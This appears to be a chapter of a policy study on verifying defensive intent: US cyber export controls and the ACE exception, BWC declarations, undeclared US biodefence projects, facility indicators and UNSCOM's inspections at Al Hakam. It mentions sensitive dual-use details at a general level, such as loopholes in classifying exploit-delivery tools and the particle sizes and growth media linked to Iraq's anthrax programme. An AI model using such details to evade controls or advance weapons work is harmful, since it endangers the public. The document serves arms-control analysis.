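A control list seems to avoid the problem of intent, because an official can compare a product with a technical description. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which about 40 states coordinate such lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Each member applies the lists through its own law. A listed product can be exported only with a government licence.

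The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Human rights groups pressed for restrictions, and in 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add "intrusion software" to the export control list.

The definition required software to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. The software also had to extract data, or change a program's normal path of execution so that the program runs instructions from outside. The pump laboratory's exploit meets this second condition because it makes the controller run the sender's commands, so it would be intrusion software if it also got past the controller's protections.

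The members controlled the products that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, such as the surveillance packages that companies sell to police forces. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it, which broadly means the technical know-how. They did not put intrusion software itself on the list.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022). Security companies objected that the definition covered legitimate products, because some protective programs also hook into other software and change how it runs. Researchers worried about the control on know-how, because reporting a flaw often requires explaining how to exploit it, and sending that explanation to a software company abroad is an export. Hinck adds that the proposal had no exceptions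 for security research and could have required a licence for any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national.

The department withdrew the proposal and tried to change the international text. The other members refused in 2016 but agreed in December 2017. They narrowed the control on software to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded updates that a system's owner has authorised. They also exempted know-how that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to a cyber incident.

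The exemption removed much of the burden on researchers, but it made the list depend on purpose again. US regulations define vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". An outsider can check who received the information, but it is harder to check why the sender sent it or whether the recipient also used it for something else.

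The technical description works better for other products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* explain that the list doesn't cover scanners that find flaws without exploiting them, or attack-testing tools that weren't designed to avoid detection. To confirm such a classification, an outsider would need a copy of the program and the skill to test it, but little knowledge of the customer.

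### How the US cyber rule works

The Bureau published a new rule in October 2021 and made it final in May 2022. The rule combines the Wassenaar list with tests of who will use an item and for what. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets exporters send most listed items abroad without a licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as it stood in August 2026, and the Bureau's guidance, an exporter has to answer roughly these questions.

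1. Do the regulations cover the transfer? They don't cover published software. Nor does a tester export anything by running attack software from a server in the United States against a client abroad.
2. Is the item on the list? Tools that create, control or deliver intrusion software are on it, and so is unpublished know-how for developing such software, unless the exporter shares it to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an incident. Exploits themselves are not.
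3. Where is it going? ACE does not apply to certain embargoed countries.
4. Who will receive it? ACE generally excludes government users from "Group D", a set of countries that raise security or proliferation concerns for the United States. In some of those countries it also excludes private users, except for favoured recipients such as banks, insurers and hospitals, and for people who need the item to fix a flaw or respond to an incident.
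5. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation? If so, ACE is unavailable whoever the recipient is.

An exporter that cannot use ACE or another exception must apply for a licence. The guidance on remote testing may also matter for AI, because a customer abroad can use a hacking model that stays on American servers. The guidance does not discuss that case.

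A test based on who the user is can give odd results for defenders. Suppose the pump laboratory wants to send a waterworks in a Group D country a tool that delivers its exploit, so that the staff can test their pumps. If the city owns the waterworks, the recipient is a government user and the laboratory needs a licence, but a bank in the same country could receive the tool without one. An outsider can at least check ownership in public records.

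Government links can be less obvious than ownership. In one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, an American security professional trains the defenders of a partner company in a Group D country. ACE covers the company's own staff, but a few local officials also plan to attend, perhaps with government consultants, so the trainer may need a licence for the same material. One company complained that having to look into researchers' government ties before talking to them would discourage cooperation. The Bureau accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the requirement because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through an intermediary.

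### The same exploit sent to three recipients

Suppose the pump laboratory is in the United States and has an unpublished exploit. It might send the exploit to the pump's manufacturer abroad, to the defence ministry of a Group D country, or to an unknown buyer who claims to be a private security firm outside Group D. The table applies only if none of these recipients is in an embargoed country or on a US blacklist.

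| Recipient | Exploit alone | Exploit with a delivery tool | What the Bureau sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private manufacturer that will fix the flaw | No licence | No licence, under ACE | No application |
| Defence ministry of a Group D country | No licence under this rule | Licence | An application, if there is a tool |
| Unknown buyer | No licence under this rule | No licence, if the buyer's claim is true and nothing suggests unauthorised use | No application |

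For the exploit alone, the cyber rule treats all three recipients alike, though other laws may not, since munitions rules can cover military exploits. The fifth question does not distinguish the recipients either, because it is a condition for using ACE, and an exploit that is not on the list doesn't need ACE.

The laboratory initially classifies its own software. It has some room for interpretation, because a program can be intrusion software and also deliver other intrusion software. The Bureau's guidance counts such a program as intrusion software, which is not on the list. A laboratory that wanted to avoid a licence could therefore describe its delivery tool as intrusion software, and the Bureau might not find out.

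Exporters could once also get round the rule by adding encryption to a hacking tool. Tools that contain encryption often fall under a separate exception, which allows most exports once the exporter or the Bureau has classified the item, according to a table by the law firm Akin Gump, *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions*. To prevent this, the Bureau added the reason-to-know condition to that exception too in 2022.

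An exporter can use ACE without filing anything with the Bureau. For the newly listed items, the Bureau estimated in the Federal Register that 1,010 shipments a year would go out under ACE and 50 would need a licence, so officials would review about one in twenty. Including items already on the list, it expected about 170 new applications a year. These estimates are rough because the Bureau had no export data for the new categories.

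A false statement would pass most easily where nobody applies for a licence. The laboratory could describe a broker as a manufacturer's repair team, and no official would read the claim. The unknown buyer could lie about working for a government, and a laboratory that wanted the sale might not look closely. A sale to the defence ministry would be the hardest to disguise, because the licence application describes the item and names a recipient whom officials can investigate. Even then, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it would not ask for the technical details of an exploitable flaw, so its reviewers would judge the sale without examining the exploit.

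### Visiting the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security can use end-use checks to test what exporters and buyers say. An official visits the foreign recipient, sometimes before the Bureau grants a licence but usually after delivery, to see whether the item is there and whether the recipient is using it as intended. The result is favourable, unfavourable or, if the official could not complete the check, unverified. In fiscal 2025 officials completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 of them before licensing and the rest after shipment, according to the Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. The total covers exports of every kind and does not count hacking tools separately.

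The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General doubts that these visits do much to deter misuse. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus. Officials rated 544 favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). One recipient company, supposedly based in Hong Kong, did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises there.

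These percentages don't measure how common cheating is. Staff were supposed to choose risky shipments, which would raise the share of bad results, but they chose inconsistently. One searched back 12 months and another up to five years, and most of those interviewed did not know or use the Bureau's main guidelines. Officials also checked less than 1% of exported items each year.

The records were also poor. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the Bureau's database. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but could not find even the visit report for seven. A favourable rating is weak evidence if nobody else can examine the inspector's basis for it.

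Staffing may be part of the problem. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Bureau's funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that it had no long-term workforce plan. More inspectors would help less with software than with machinery, because software is easy to copy.

### Records and penalties against stated intent

The strongest argument for these rules is that investigators can prove a violation without having to prove a secret motive. An exporter applying for a licence must file a description of the item, which officials can later compare with what it shipped. Under the reason-to-know test, exporters cannot safely rely on a buyer's assurances when the circumstances suggest otherwise. A 2025 law described by Akin Gump also requires the Bureau to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on licence applications that involve blacklisted organisations.

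The Bureau of Industry and Security counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for export violations in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing computer chips, agreed to a $95 million penalty for exports to blacklisted parties in China. Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty in February 2026 for sending chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted party. In both cases the violation depended on who received the products, which is easier to establish than what the recipient meant to do with them.

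Critics can reply that most of this begins only after an exporter has admitted that a rule applies. The exporter classifies the item, decides whether the recipient is a government user and judges whether there is reason for suspicion. Enforcement is also slow. The auditors found that the Bureau had opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 but had closed only seven. A case generally takes four or five years to close, and by then an exploit may be useless to an attacker or may already have caused harm.

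The penalties make false statements riskier for companies that export often and keep good records. They are less useful for checking a defensive-only pledge. If the pump laboratory sold its exploit to a broker, it would break its promise to share exploits only with the manufacturer. But the cyber rule would not require a licence for the sale, so the Bureau would probably have no record of it.

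## Declarations, project records and internal legal review

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have agreed to report on their biological work every year, even if no one suspects them of breaking the treaty. These reports, called confidence-building measures, are the treaty's only formal means of showing other countries what a defensive programme is doing.

### What governments report, and who reads it

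Member states introduced the reports in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's work. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's small secretariat, lists what they now cover: each government's high-risk laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication policies, relevant laws, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine plants. Each report is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year.

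Biodefence has its own declaration form, A2. Leitenberg points out that it covers only facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to the national biodefence programme. A government that wants to omit a laboratory can therefore argue that biodefence is a small part of the laboratory's work.

In 2024 a record 113 countries filed a report. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members (57%) had filed that year's report, and the secretariat expected a new record. Outsiders can read far fewer, because each government decides whether to publish its report or restrict it to other members. In August 2025 only 35% of the 102 reports received by then were public, according to a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). That is about 36 reports, or roughly one for every five members.

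Officials with access to all the reports seldom read them. At a workshop in late 2024, the secretariat surveyed about 60 national officials who handle BWC matters. Of these, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever, and only 7% regularly. The sample was not representative, but officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop are probably more interested than most.

Nobody has the job of checking the reports either. The secretariat receives, distributes and counts them. Its chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates at the briefing that the reports were not designed as tools for assessing compliance, and he avoided calling them declarations. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues mention a "dearth of analysis" and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

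The forms have changed little since 1991. In August 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed on a text about how to handle proposals to change them, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreement lapses unless every member accepts the whole package it belongs to. The last negotiating session is due on 7–11 December.

### Three projects the United States did not declare

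The United States reported well by the standards of the declaration system. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports an analysis of 1998 data which found that the country had declared 18 biodefence facilities, 1,063 full-time and part-time staff and about $88 million in funding. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three projects that the United States had kept secret.

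The CIA began Project Clear Vision in 1997. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet-designed bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. The agency asked its spies to find or buy one, and when they failed, it had a replica made. The contractor Battelle ran two sets of tests to see how well the replica spread a harmless substitute for germs in different atmospheric conditions. Intelligence officials stressed that the replica lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

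The CIA's lawyers concluded that the treaty permitted the project because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after work had begun. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also found no violation. After the tests ended in 2000, the departments debated the question again and could not agree. A State Department official held that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Another official said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb." The CIA kept to its interpretation but closed the project.

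Accounts differ on when the State Department objected. Miller and colleagues place the dispute after the tests, whereas Leitenberg writes that the government approved the project over the objection of a legal adviser in the department. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, counts three occasions between mid-1999 and early 2001 when people questioned the project. The timing matters because an agency that goes ahead despite a known objection behaves worse than one that hears the objection only afterwards. A dated project record would show which happened.

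In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested whether a terrorist or a hostile state could build a germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment without anyone noticing. Its staff bought the parts in the United States and Europe and assembled them at a former nuclear test site in Nevada, for $1.6 million. The plant made about two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax, in particles small enough to inhale. The organisers had hoped to find a telltale pattern in the purchases, but found none. This suggests that outsiders could miss a small plant even if they watched the equipment trade.

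Zanders and colleagues report that CIA legal reviews cleared Bacchus too, because its purpose was defensive and nobody intended to make a real weapons agent. But the Pentagon did not report the plant to the White House, so officials there did not know about the project and could not object to it.

Project Jefferson was a wider programme of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Its controversial part was a plan to copy a Russian strain of anthrax. In 1995 Russian scientists disclosed that they had put genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into anthrax, and they later reported that the modified strain defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers with a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against this strain. Russia promised a sample but never sent one.

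The CIA first planned to copy the strain, but hesitated because it had no specific report that anyone was turning the strain into a weapon. According to Leitenberg, the US Army's medical institute had declined to repeat this work because it might infringe the BWC. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan to make a gram or less. Pentagon lawyers found that the plan complied with the treaty, and the department gave final approval in October, after the plan had become public.

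The United States had not included any of the three projects in its declarations, but some omissions were more serious than others. A report on Clear Vision's first year was due in April 1998. The new anthrax strain did not yet exist in September 2001, and Zanders and colleagues note that the United States would not have had to declare it by then. Enemark cautions in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the three journalists seem to be the only public source on these projects.

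### Test chambers missing from the forms

Some of the undeclared work was not secret. The United States did not declare the two germ-dispersal chambers at Edgewood Arsenal, which measured 70 and 155 cubic metres, or a third that began operating at the Nevada Test Site around 1998.

The Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on biological and chemical equipment, covers such chambers from 1 cubic metre upwards. The inspection protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have required members to declare any chamber of 5 cubic metres or more. The Edgewood chambers were 14 and 31 times that size. Neither threshold obliged the United States to list the Edgewood chambers on its forms, but both show that specialists considered much smaller chambers worth knowing about.

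Rosenberg found a brief description of the Edgewood work in an appendix to a report by the Department of Energy, which ran the project. She found no mention of it in that year's reports on Edgewood, which belongs to the army. A reader of public documents could therefore have found work that the official declaration left out.

Leitenberg's explanation is that the United States declared only projects run by the Defense Department and its contractors, and not all of those. Work at the Department of Energy or the CIA went unreported. Other countries may also omit projects without meaning to hide anything. The secretariat has heard that many officials who compile the reports lack the legal authority to demand information from other parts of their own government.

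### What the lawyers decided and what outsiders could see

The American system of internal review was fairly thorough on paper. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokesperson, said work on the anthrax strain would not begin until officials had finished consultations between agencies, legal reviews and briefings to Congress. Such a procedure requires someone to write down the reason for a project before it starts, and gives people outside the laboratory a chance to object.

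Clear Vision and Bacchus show how much internal legal review depends on who takes part. The first lawyers to assess Clear Vision worked for the agency that wanted to do it. No central office vetted such proposals, and although President Clinton took a close interest in germ weapons, he never received a briefing on any of them. A former senior Clinton White House official conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking the projects against the country's arms-control promises.

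The lawyers may also have been applying American law rather than the treaty itself. The American law that implements the BWC makes an exception for delivery systems with a "protective" purpose, but the treaty does not. A lawyer could therefore have correctly found Clear Vision legal under American law even if the treaty prohibited it. Enemark suggests that this difference may have led officials to think the project was legitimate.

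American and British defence officials met in London in November 2000 to discuss non-lethal weapons. The report of the meeting claimed that in the United States the relevant treaties, including the BWC, did not apply to the Department of Justice or the Department of Energy. It recommended agreements with those departments on promising technologies that the Pentagon could not pursue. Leitenberg calls the idea that the treaty binds only one department "ludicrous". The document doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice, but it shows why an outsider would want to read the legal reasoning as well as the conclusion.

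In 2001 the US government told outsiders only the conclusion of its internal legal review. The White House spokesperson said the work was "fully in accordance" with the treaty. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called this reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". The public knew about the earlier disagreement inside the government only because officials had told reporters about it.

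An agency could release more without giving away technical secrets. Suppose the imaginary pump laboratory kept a file on every exploit, with the reason for writing it, the name of the reviewer, the date of approval and any objection. An auditor could check whether approval came before the work, whether the reviewer answered to the head of the project, and whether the laboratory built more than the reviewer had approved. The stated reason might still be false, but the laboratory would have to invent it in advance and keep it consistent with everything it did later.

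### Whether the treaty allows a model bomb

Enemark goes through the three projects one by one and compares them with Article I of the BWC.

| Project | Argument that it was legal | Argument that it was not | Enemark's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | The purpose was defensive and the device could not work as a bomb | The treaty bans delivery devices without an exception for defence | The most likely of the three to have broken the treaty |
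| Bacchus | It made a small amount of harmless bacteria to study a threat | It assembled everything needed for a germ weapon except the germ | Questionable at best |
| Jefferson | A small sample of a known strain would test a vaccine | A strain that defeats a vaccine has no peaceful use | Closer to being permissible |

The argument over Clear Vision depends on a distinction in Article I. The exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins, but not equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". In Enemark's view, "designed" refers to how the object was engineered, not what its owner intends, just as a rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets.

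James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, supports the strict reading. He has explained that the negotiators never meant to permit delivery devices for defence, since countries could then have built all the components of a weapon in the name of defence. But when reporters described the secret research to him in 2001, he called it "foolish, but not illegal". The CIA could also point out that the treaty's wording includes "for hostile purposes", and that its device, which had no fuse, was only part of a bomb. Rosenberg doesn't think the missing fuse matters, because the testers must have set the device off somehow to see how it spread its contents.

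If the strict reading is right, a bomblet is a violation whatever its purpose, as it would be under a complete ban. On the CIA's reading, an inspector who found one would also have to learn why the laboratory built it, and would probably depend on the laboratory's own lawyers for the answer.

### The dispute over threat assessment

The legal question is part of a wider disagreement about whether defenders should build what an attacker might use. James Petro and Seth Carus argue that defence requires threat assessment, and the officials behind the three projects held a similar view. The United States had given up germ weapons decades earlier and knew relatively little about how modern ones worked. Jefferson is the best example, because the army was vaccinating its soldiers against anthrax and there was a published reason to fear that a vaccine might fail. Enemark accepts that such experiments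 may be worth the risk when they address a specific threat.

Critics doubt that most threat assessment is so specific. Leitenberg, Leonard and Richard Spertzel, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, titled their article on the subject "Biodefense Crossing the Line". Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, warned of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an enemy would solve a technical problem the way the analyst would. An attacker could modify a germ in so many ways that a defence against one imagined version may be useless against the real one. Enemark adds that defence planners who keep inventing new threats to study would put their country in an arms race with itself.

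Work on pox viruses shows how a project can drift in this direction. In 2003 a government-funded team at Saint Louis University repeated an Australian experiment that had modified mousepox, and found that a combination of antiviral drugs protected mice against the altered virus. The team later applied the same technique to cowpox, which can infect people. Unlike the mousepox experiment, which tested a treatment for something that already existed, the cowpox work created a danger that nobody was known to have made before.

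Tucker also feared a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a new pathogen or the knowledge of how to make it leaks to the enemies the research was meant to guard against. Rosenberg doubts that the Clear Vision test results would have changed how anyone responded to a bomblet attack, because planners should assume the worst in any case. This seems right for evacuation plans, but less so for deciding where to put detectors.

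Another drawback is that other countries can copy the excuse. A European official told Brugger that the American disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The United States did not always give others the same benefit of the doubt. In 2004 the deputy director of a new American biodefence centre summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". The next year a State Department report accused China of keeping elements of an offensive programme and cited China's published studies of how bacteria survive in the air.

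The two sides are closest to agreeing on threats for which there is evidence. According to Zanders and colleagues, the CIA's own rule required this kind of research to be supported by credible intelligence that an adversary was developing or deploying the weapon in question. That is a better test than defensive intent, because a reviewer with the right clearance can ask for the intelligence report and check its date. The public could not see the report, so the test would still be of little use to them, and an agency that badly wanted to do an experiment might accept weak intelligence.

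Some critics have proposed limits that outsiders could check more easily. A group of non-governmental organisations drafted a code of conduct in 2002, which Rosenberg reproduces. Under the code, governments could keep the results of biodefence work confidential, but not the type of work or its location. They would not build delivery devices for any purpose or create new pathogens for threat assessment. Leonard similarly thought research on germs or munitions could be justified in some cases, provided scientists and the public could examine it. American officials objected that such openness would reveal the country's weaknesses to adversaries.

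### False alarms and false reassurance

More openness helps only if readers interpret the information well. Piller and Yamamoto listed 86 Pentagon projects as suspicious, but nobody could reconstruct the list. Their work shows how easily a reader can mistake ordinary research for offensive work. They sorted the projects by possible offensive use, and one project could count under several headings. "Novel BW agents" was by far the largest heading, with 51 projects. Only five projects came under aerosol delivery, which is much closer to making a weapon.

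Their method made a high count likely. For instance, they listed new agents, ways to defeat vaccines, greater toxin production and "supertoxins" as logical offensive applications of vaccine development, so almost any vaccine project could qualify. They also chose only from the 329 projects whose summaries they had managed to obtain, so we cannot use the 86 to estimate what share of the whole programme was suspicious.

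The Sunshine Project's mistake about the German army's laboratories was more specific. A short public record of where the laboratories got their resistant strain of the tularemia (rabbit fever) bacterium, and why the strain carried marker genes, might have prevented it.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. The American declarations of the late 1990s listed many laboratories, staff and budgets, but gave no sign of a bomblet or a germ factory. A reader could easily have assumed that such a detailed list was complete. Declarations are most misleading when they are mostly true, because checking a few entries and finding them correct reveals nothing about what is missing.

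### What a declaration can still achieve

A declaration commits a government to a version of events on a particular date. If other evidence later emerges, critics can show that the declaration was incomplete without proving what anyone intended. This happened to the United States in 2001. Lawyers still disagree about whether Clear Vision broke the treaty, but the United States left the project off its forms. The exposure may have had some effect, since the United States published its 2004 report online, which Enemark took as a sign of greater openness.

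A missing declaration gives other countries a reason to ask questions, though the explanation may be ordinary. In August 2025, 35 members had never filed a declaration, down from 62 in 2020. About half of the officials surveyed at the secretariat's workshop said they needed guidance or substantial help to prepare one. A missing declaration is harder to excuse from a country with large military laboratories than from a poor country with no biodefence programme and one overworked official.

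The pump laboratory could make the same kind of commitment by publishing a yearly count of the exploits it holds and giving an auditor the full list. If an exploit it had made later turned up in an attack and was not on the list, the laboratory could not defend itself by saying its intentions were good. But someone would first have to find the exploit and trace it to the laboratory. Clear Vision stayed hidden from the public for about four years, until officials talked to journalists.

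## What inspectors found in biological and chemical laboratories

Inspectors can look for work that a declaration leaves out, such as the replica bomblet missing from the American declarations. They seldom find evidence as clear as a weapon. Most equipment in a biological laboratory has several uses, so inspectors rely on indicators, which are observable features thought to be more common in offensive programmes than in defensive ones.

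### Forty signs of a weapons plant

In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center drew up a list called "Signatures for Biological Warfare Facilities", which Leitenberg reprints in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The reprinted version contrasts a weapons facility with a legitimate one on 39 points, grouped under five headings: funding and personnel, buildings and security, technical matters, safety, and "process flow" (the route from raw material to stored product). Leitenberg thinks the list separates the two kinds of site reasonably well.

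But the legitimate facility on the American list is essentially a commercial drug or vaccine maker. A military laboratory that honestly works on vaccines and detectors differs from such a company in many of the same ways a weapons plant does. The list does not cover that kind of laboratory, so the last column of this table adds a judgement about it.

| Weapons facility | Legitimate facility | Honest biodefence laboratory |
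|---|---|---|
| Military funding | Private or non-military funding | Usually military |
| Guard towers, motion detectors, elite guards | Badges at most | Often strict security, because the germs are dangerous |
| Aerosol test chambers | None | Likely, for testing masks and detectors |
| Disease-causing strains | Harmless strains | Disease-causing strains |
| Tests aimed at killing animals | Tests aimed at protecting animals | Both, since vaccine trials may also infect unvaccinated animals for comparison |
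| No commercial products | Commercial products | Usually none |
| Raw materials do not match output | Raw materials match output | Should match |
| Bulk product in sealed containers, hard to identify | Labels with product, batch and date | Should have labels |
| Equipment for filling weapons | Equipment for filling bottles | None, except perhaps for threat assessment |

On a rough count, more than half of the 39 signs of a weapons facility would also fit a laboratory doing only defensive research. All nine safety signs would, including decontamination showers, filters on outgoing air and special treatment of waste, because any laboratory that handles dangerous germs needs them. The signs that fit it badly mostly concern quantity, storage and filling. An inspector who simply counted signs would therefore suspect almost every biodefence laboratory, but concentrating on production would miss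 offensive research that had not reached that stage.

Leitenberg adds that a single indicator may mean nothing. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention certainly keeps germs that don't occur naturally in its area, and very likely has high security. A second American list included professions to look for, such as microbiologists and veterinarians, but thousands of civilian institutions employ them.

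Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service produced its own list of signs in 1993. It included a fermenter of more than 50 litres, a tenth of the size on the American list, and an outbreak of a dangerous disease not typical of the region, as had happened at Sverdlovsk in 1979 after an accident at a Soviet weapons installation. Leitenberg calls this list "superindicative" because it describes the most that a large and ambitious programme would have. A small programme could avoid most of the signs.

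A more recent proposal looks at how people run a laboratory. In 2025 Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, suggested scoring each facility on four indicators:

- technical risk, such as unexplained possession of dangerous agents or poor containment
- executive oversight, including safety committees and training
- negligence, such as missing risk assessments or poor records
- transparency, including whether the facility accepts audits and peer review

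Each score runs from 1 (good) to 4 (bad), and the average places the facility in one of four tiers. Tier 4 means there is strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and could be grounds for a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope that governments would find the grade easier to accept because it is not an accusation of making weapons.

The framework would probably be good at finding careless laboratories, but it seems less suited to finding a disciplined weapons laboratory, which could have an excellent safety committee and tidy records. Averaging the scores makes this worse, because a facility with the worst score for technical risk and the best for everything else would average 1.75, close to the "likely peaceful" second tier. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that combining safety with security can make it harder to tell accidents from violations.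 They also say that poorer countries would need help to meet the standards, and that the BWC has no trained auditors to apply them.

### The animal-feed factory at Al Hakam

Iraq is the best-documented test of inspection by indicators. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to check. Its inspectors could arrive without notice, install cameras, interview staff and read a site's records. No company or government has offered outsiders anything like this access in a voluntary pledge.

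Iraq at first admitted only to a small programme of military research at one site, Salman Pak. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq claimed that ten people had worked there between 1986 and 1990 and had produced ten basic research papers on three bacteria. It presented Al Hakam, a large isolated plant, as a civilian factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. The Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat* records that Iraq also spoke of growing a bacterium that kills crop pests. Multiple sources later told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that the pesticide work was cover for the equipment.

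UNSCOM first inspected Al Hakam in September 1991. By then Iraq had removed documents, decontaminated and renovated buildings and prepared cover stories, according to the UN Security Council's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), a review of the inspectors' experience. The inspectors took several samples from the equipment, and a single outside laboratory found no trace of biological weapons agents in them.

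The inspectors returned in each of the next three years and noticed features that made little sense for a feed factory. Air-defence units surrounded the site, some structures resembled bunkers, and the builders had apparently worked in a great hurry. The economic case for making the protein was weak. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had planned Al Hakam as the next stage of a weapons programme, but found no evidence that Iraq had already made anything for the programme there.

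The inspectors also disagreed among themselves. In April 1994 a team of 21 led by Volker Beck, a German, visited 30 sites. Its internal report concluded that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, and that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities. The report "infuriated" some of the team and UNSCOM's analysts, according to a 1999 book by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) summarises Trevan's account.

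The argument about containment was wrong, though some of the best specialists had accepted it. They expected Iraq to follow the safety standards of developed countries, and thought it might be making viruses or dried bacteria. But Iraq had produced bacteria by a process with only a moderate risk of airborne contamination. Al Hakam would have looked innocent on most of the safety measures in the 1993 American list, because its owners had protected their workers less than the inspectors thought necessary.

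### Seventeen missing tonnes

In autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected and tried a different method, called a material balance. Inspectors added up the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria) that Iraq had acquired, then subtracted what it still had or could show it had used.

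In 1988 an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, supposedly for tests in hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg of such media a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

UNSCOM found some 22 tonnes still in storage, which left about 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the Gulf War along with the paperwork. None had gone to regions without riots, and nobody had resupplied the hospitals afterwards although plenty remained in good condition. (The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives slightly different totals, 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing.)

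The packaging didn't suit hospital use either. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy packs of up to a kilogram, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It also left out the types that hospitals use most and included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. UNSCOM then learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and discovered that the Health Ministry had kept ordering its usual small packs throughout. Iraq produced documents showing deliveries to the ministry, but later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

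Other purchases strengthened the case. In 1989 Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, a size suited to spreading disease through the air rather than killing crop pests. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, though Iraq denied it. Iraq had also falsified a certificate for one of Al Hakam's fermenters, claiming the fermenter was for another site.

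None of this proved that anyone had made a weapon. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the UN Security Council only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the materials to produce agents for biological weapons. Iraq offered to resolve the biological questions, but only after UNSCOM agreed to close every other subject (UN Security Council, 1995). Iraq badly wanted sanctions to end, and the unexplained medium was preventing that.

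In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents at Al Hakam. A month later General Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration and admitted to a far larger programme that had put agents into weapons. On 20 August Iraqi officials directed the head of UNSCOM to a farm that they said had belonged to Kamel. According to a later report to the UN Security Council (1995), the UNSCOM team found boxes in a locked chicken house there, holding more than half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme. Iraq had insisted for years that it had destroyed all such documents.

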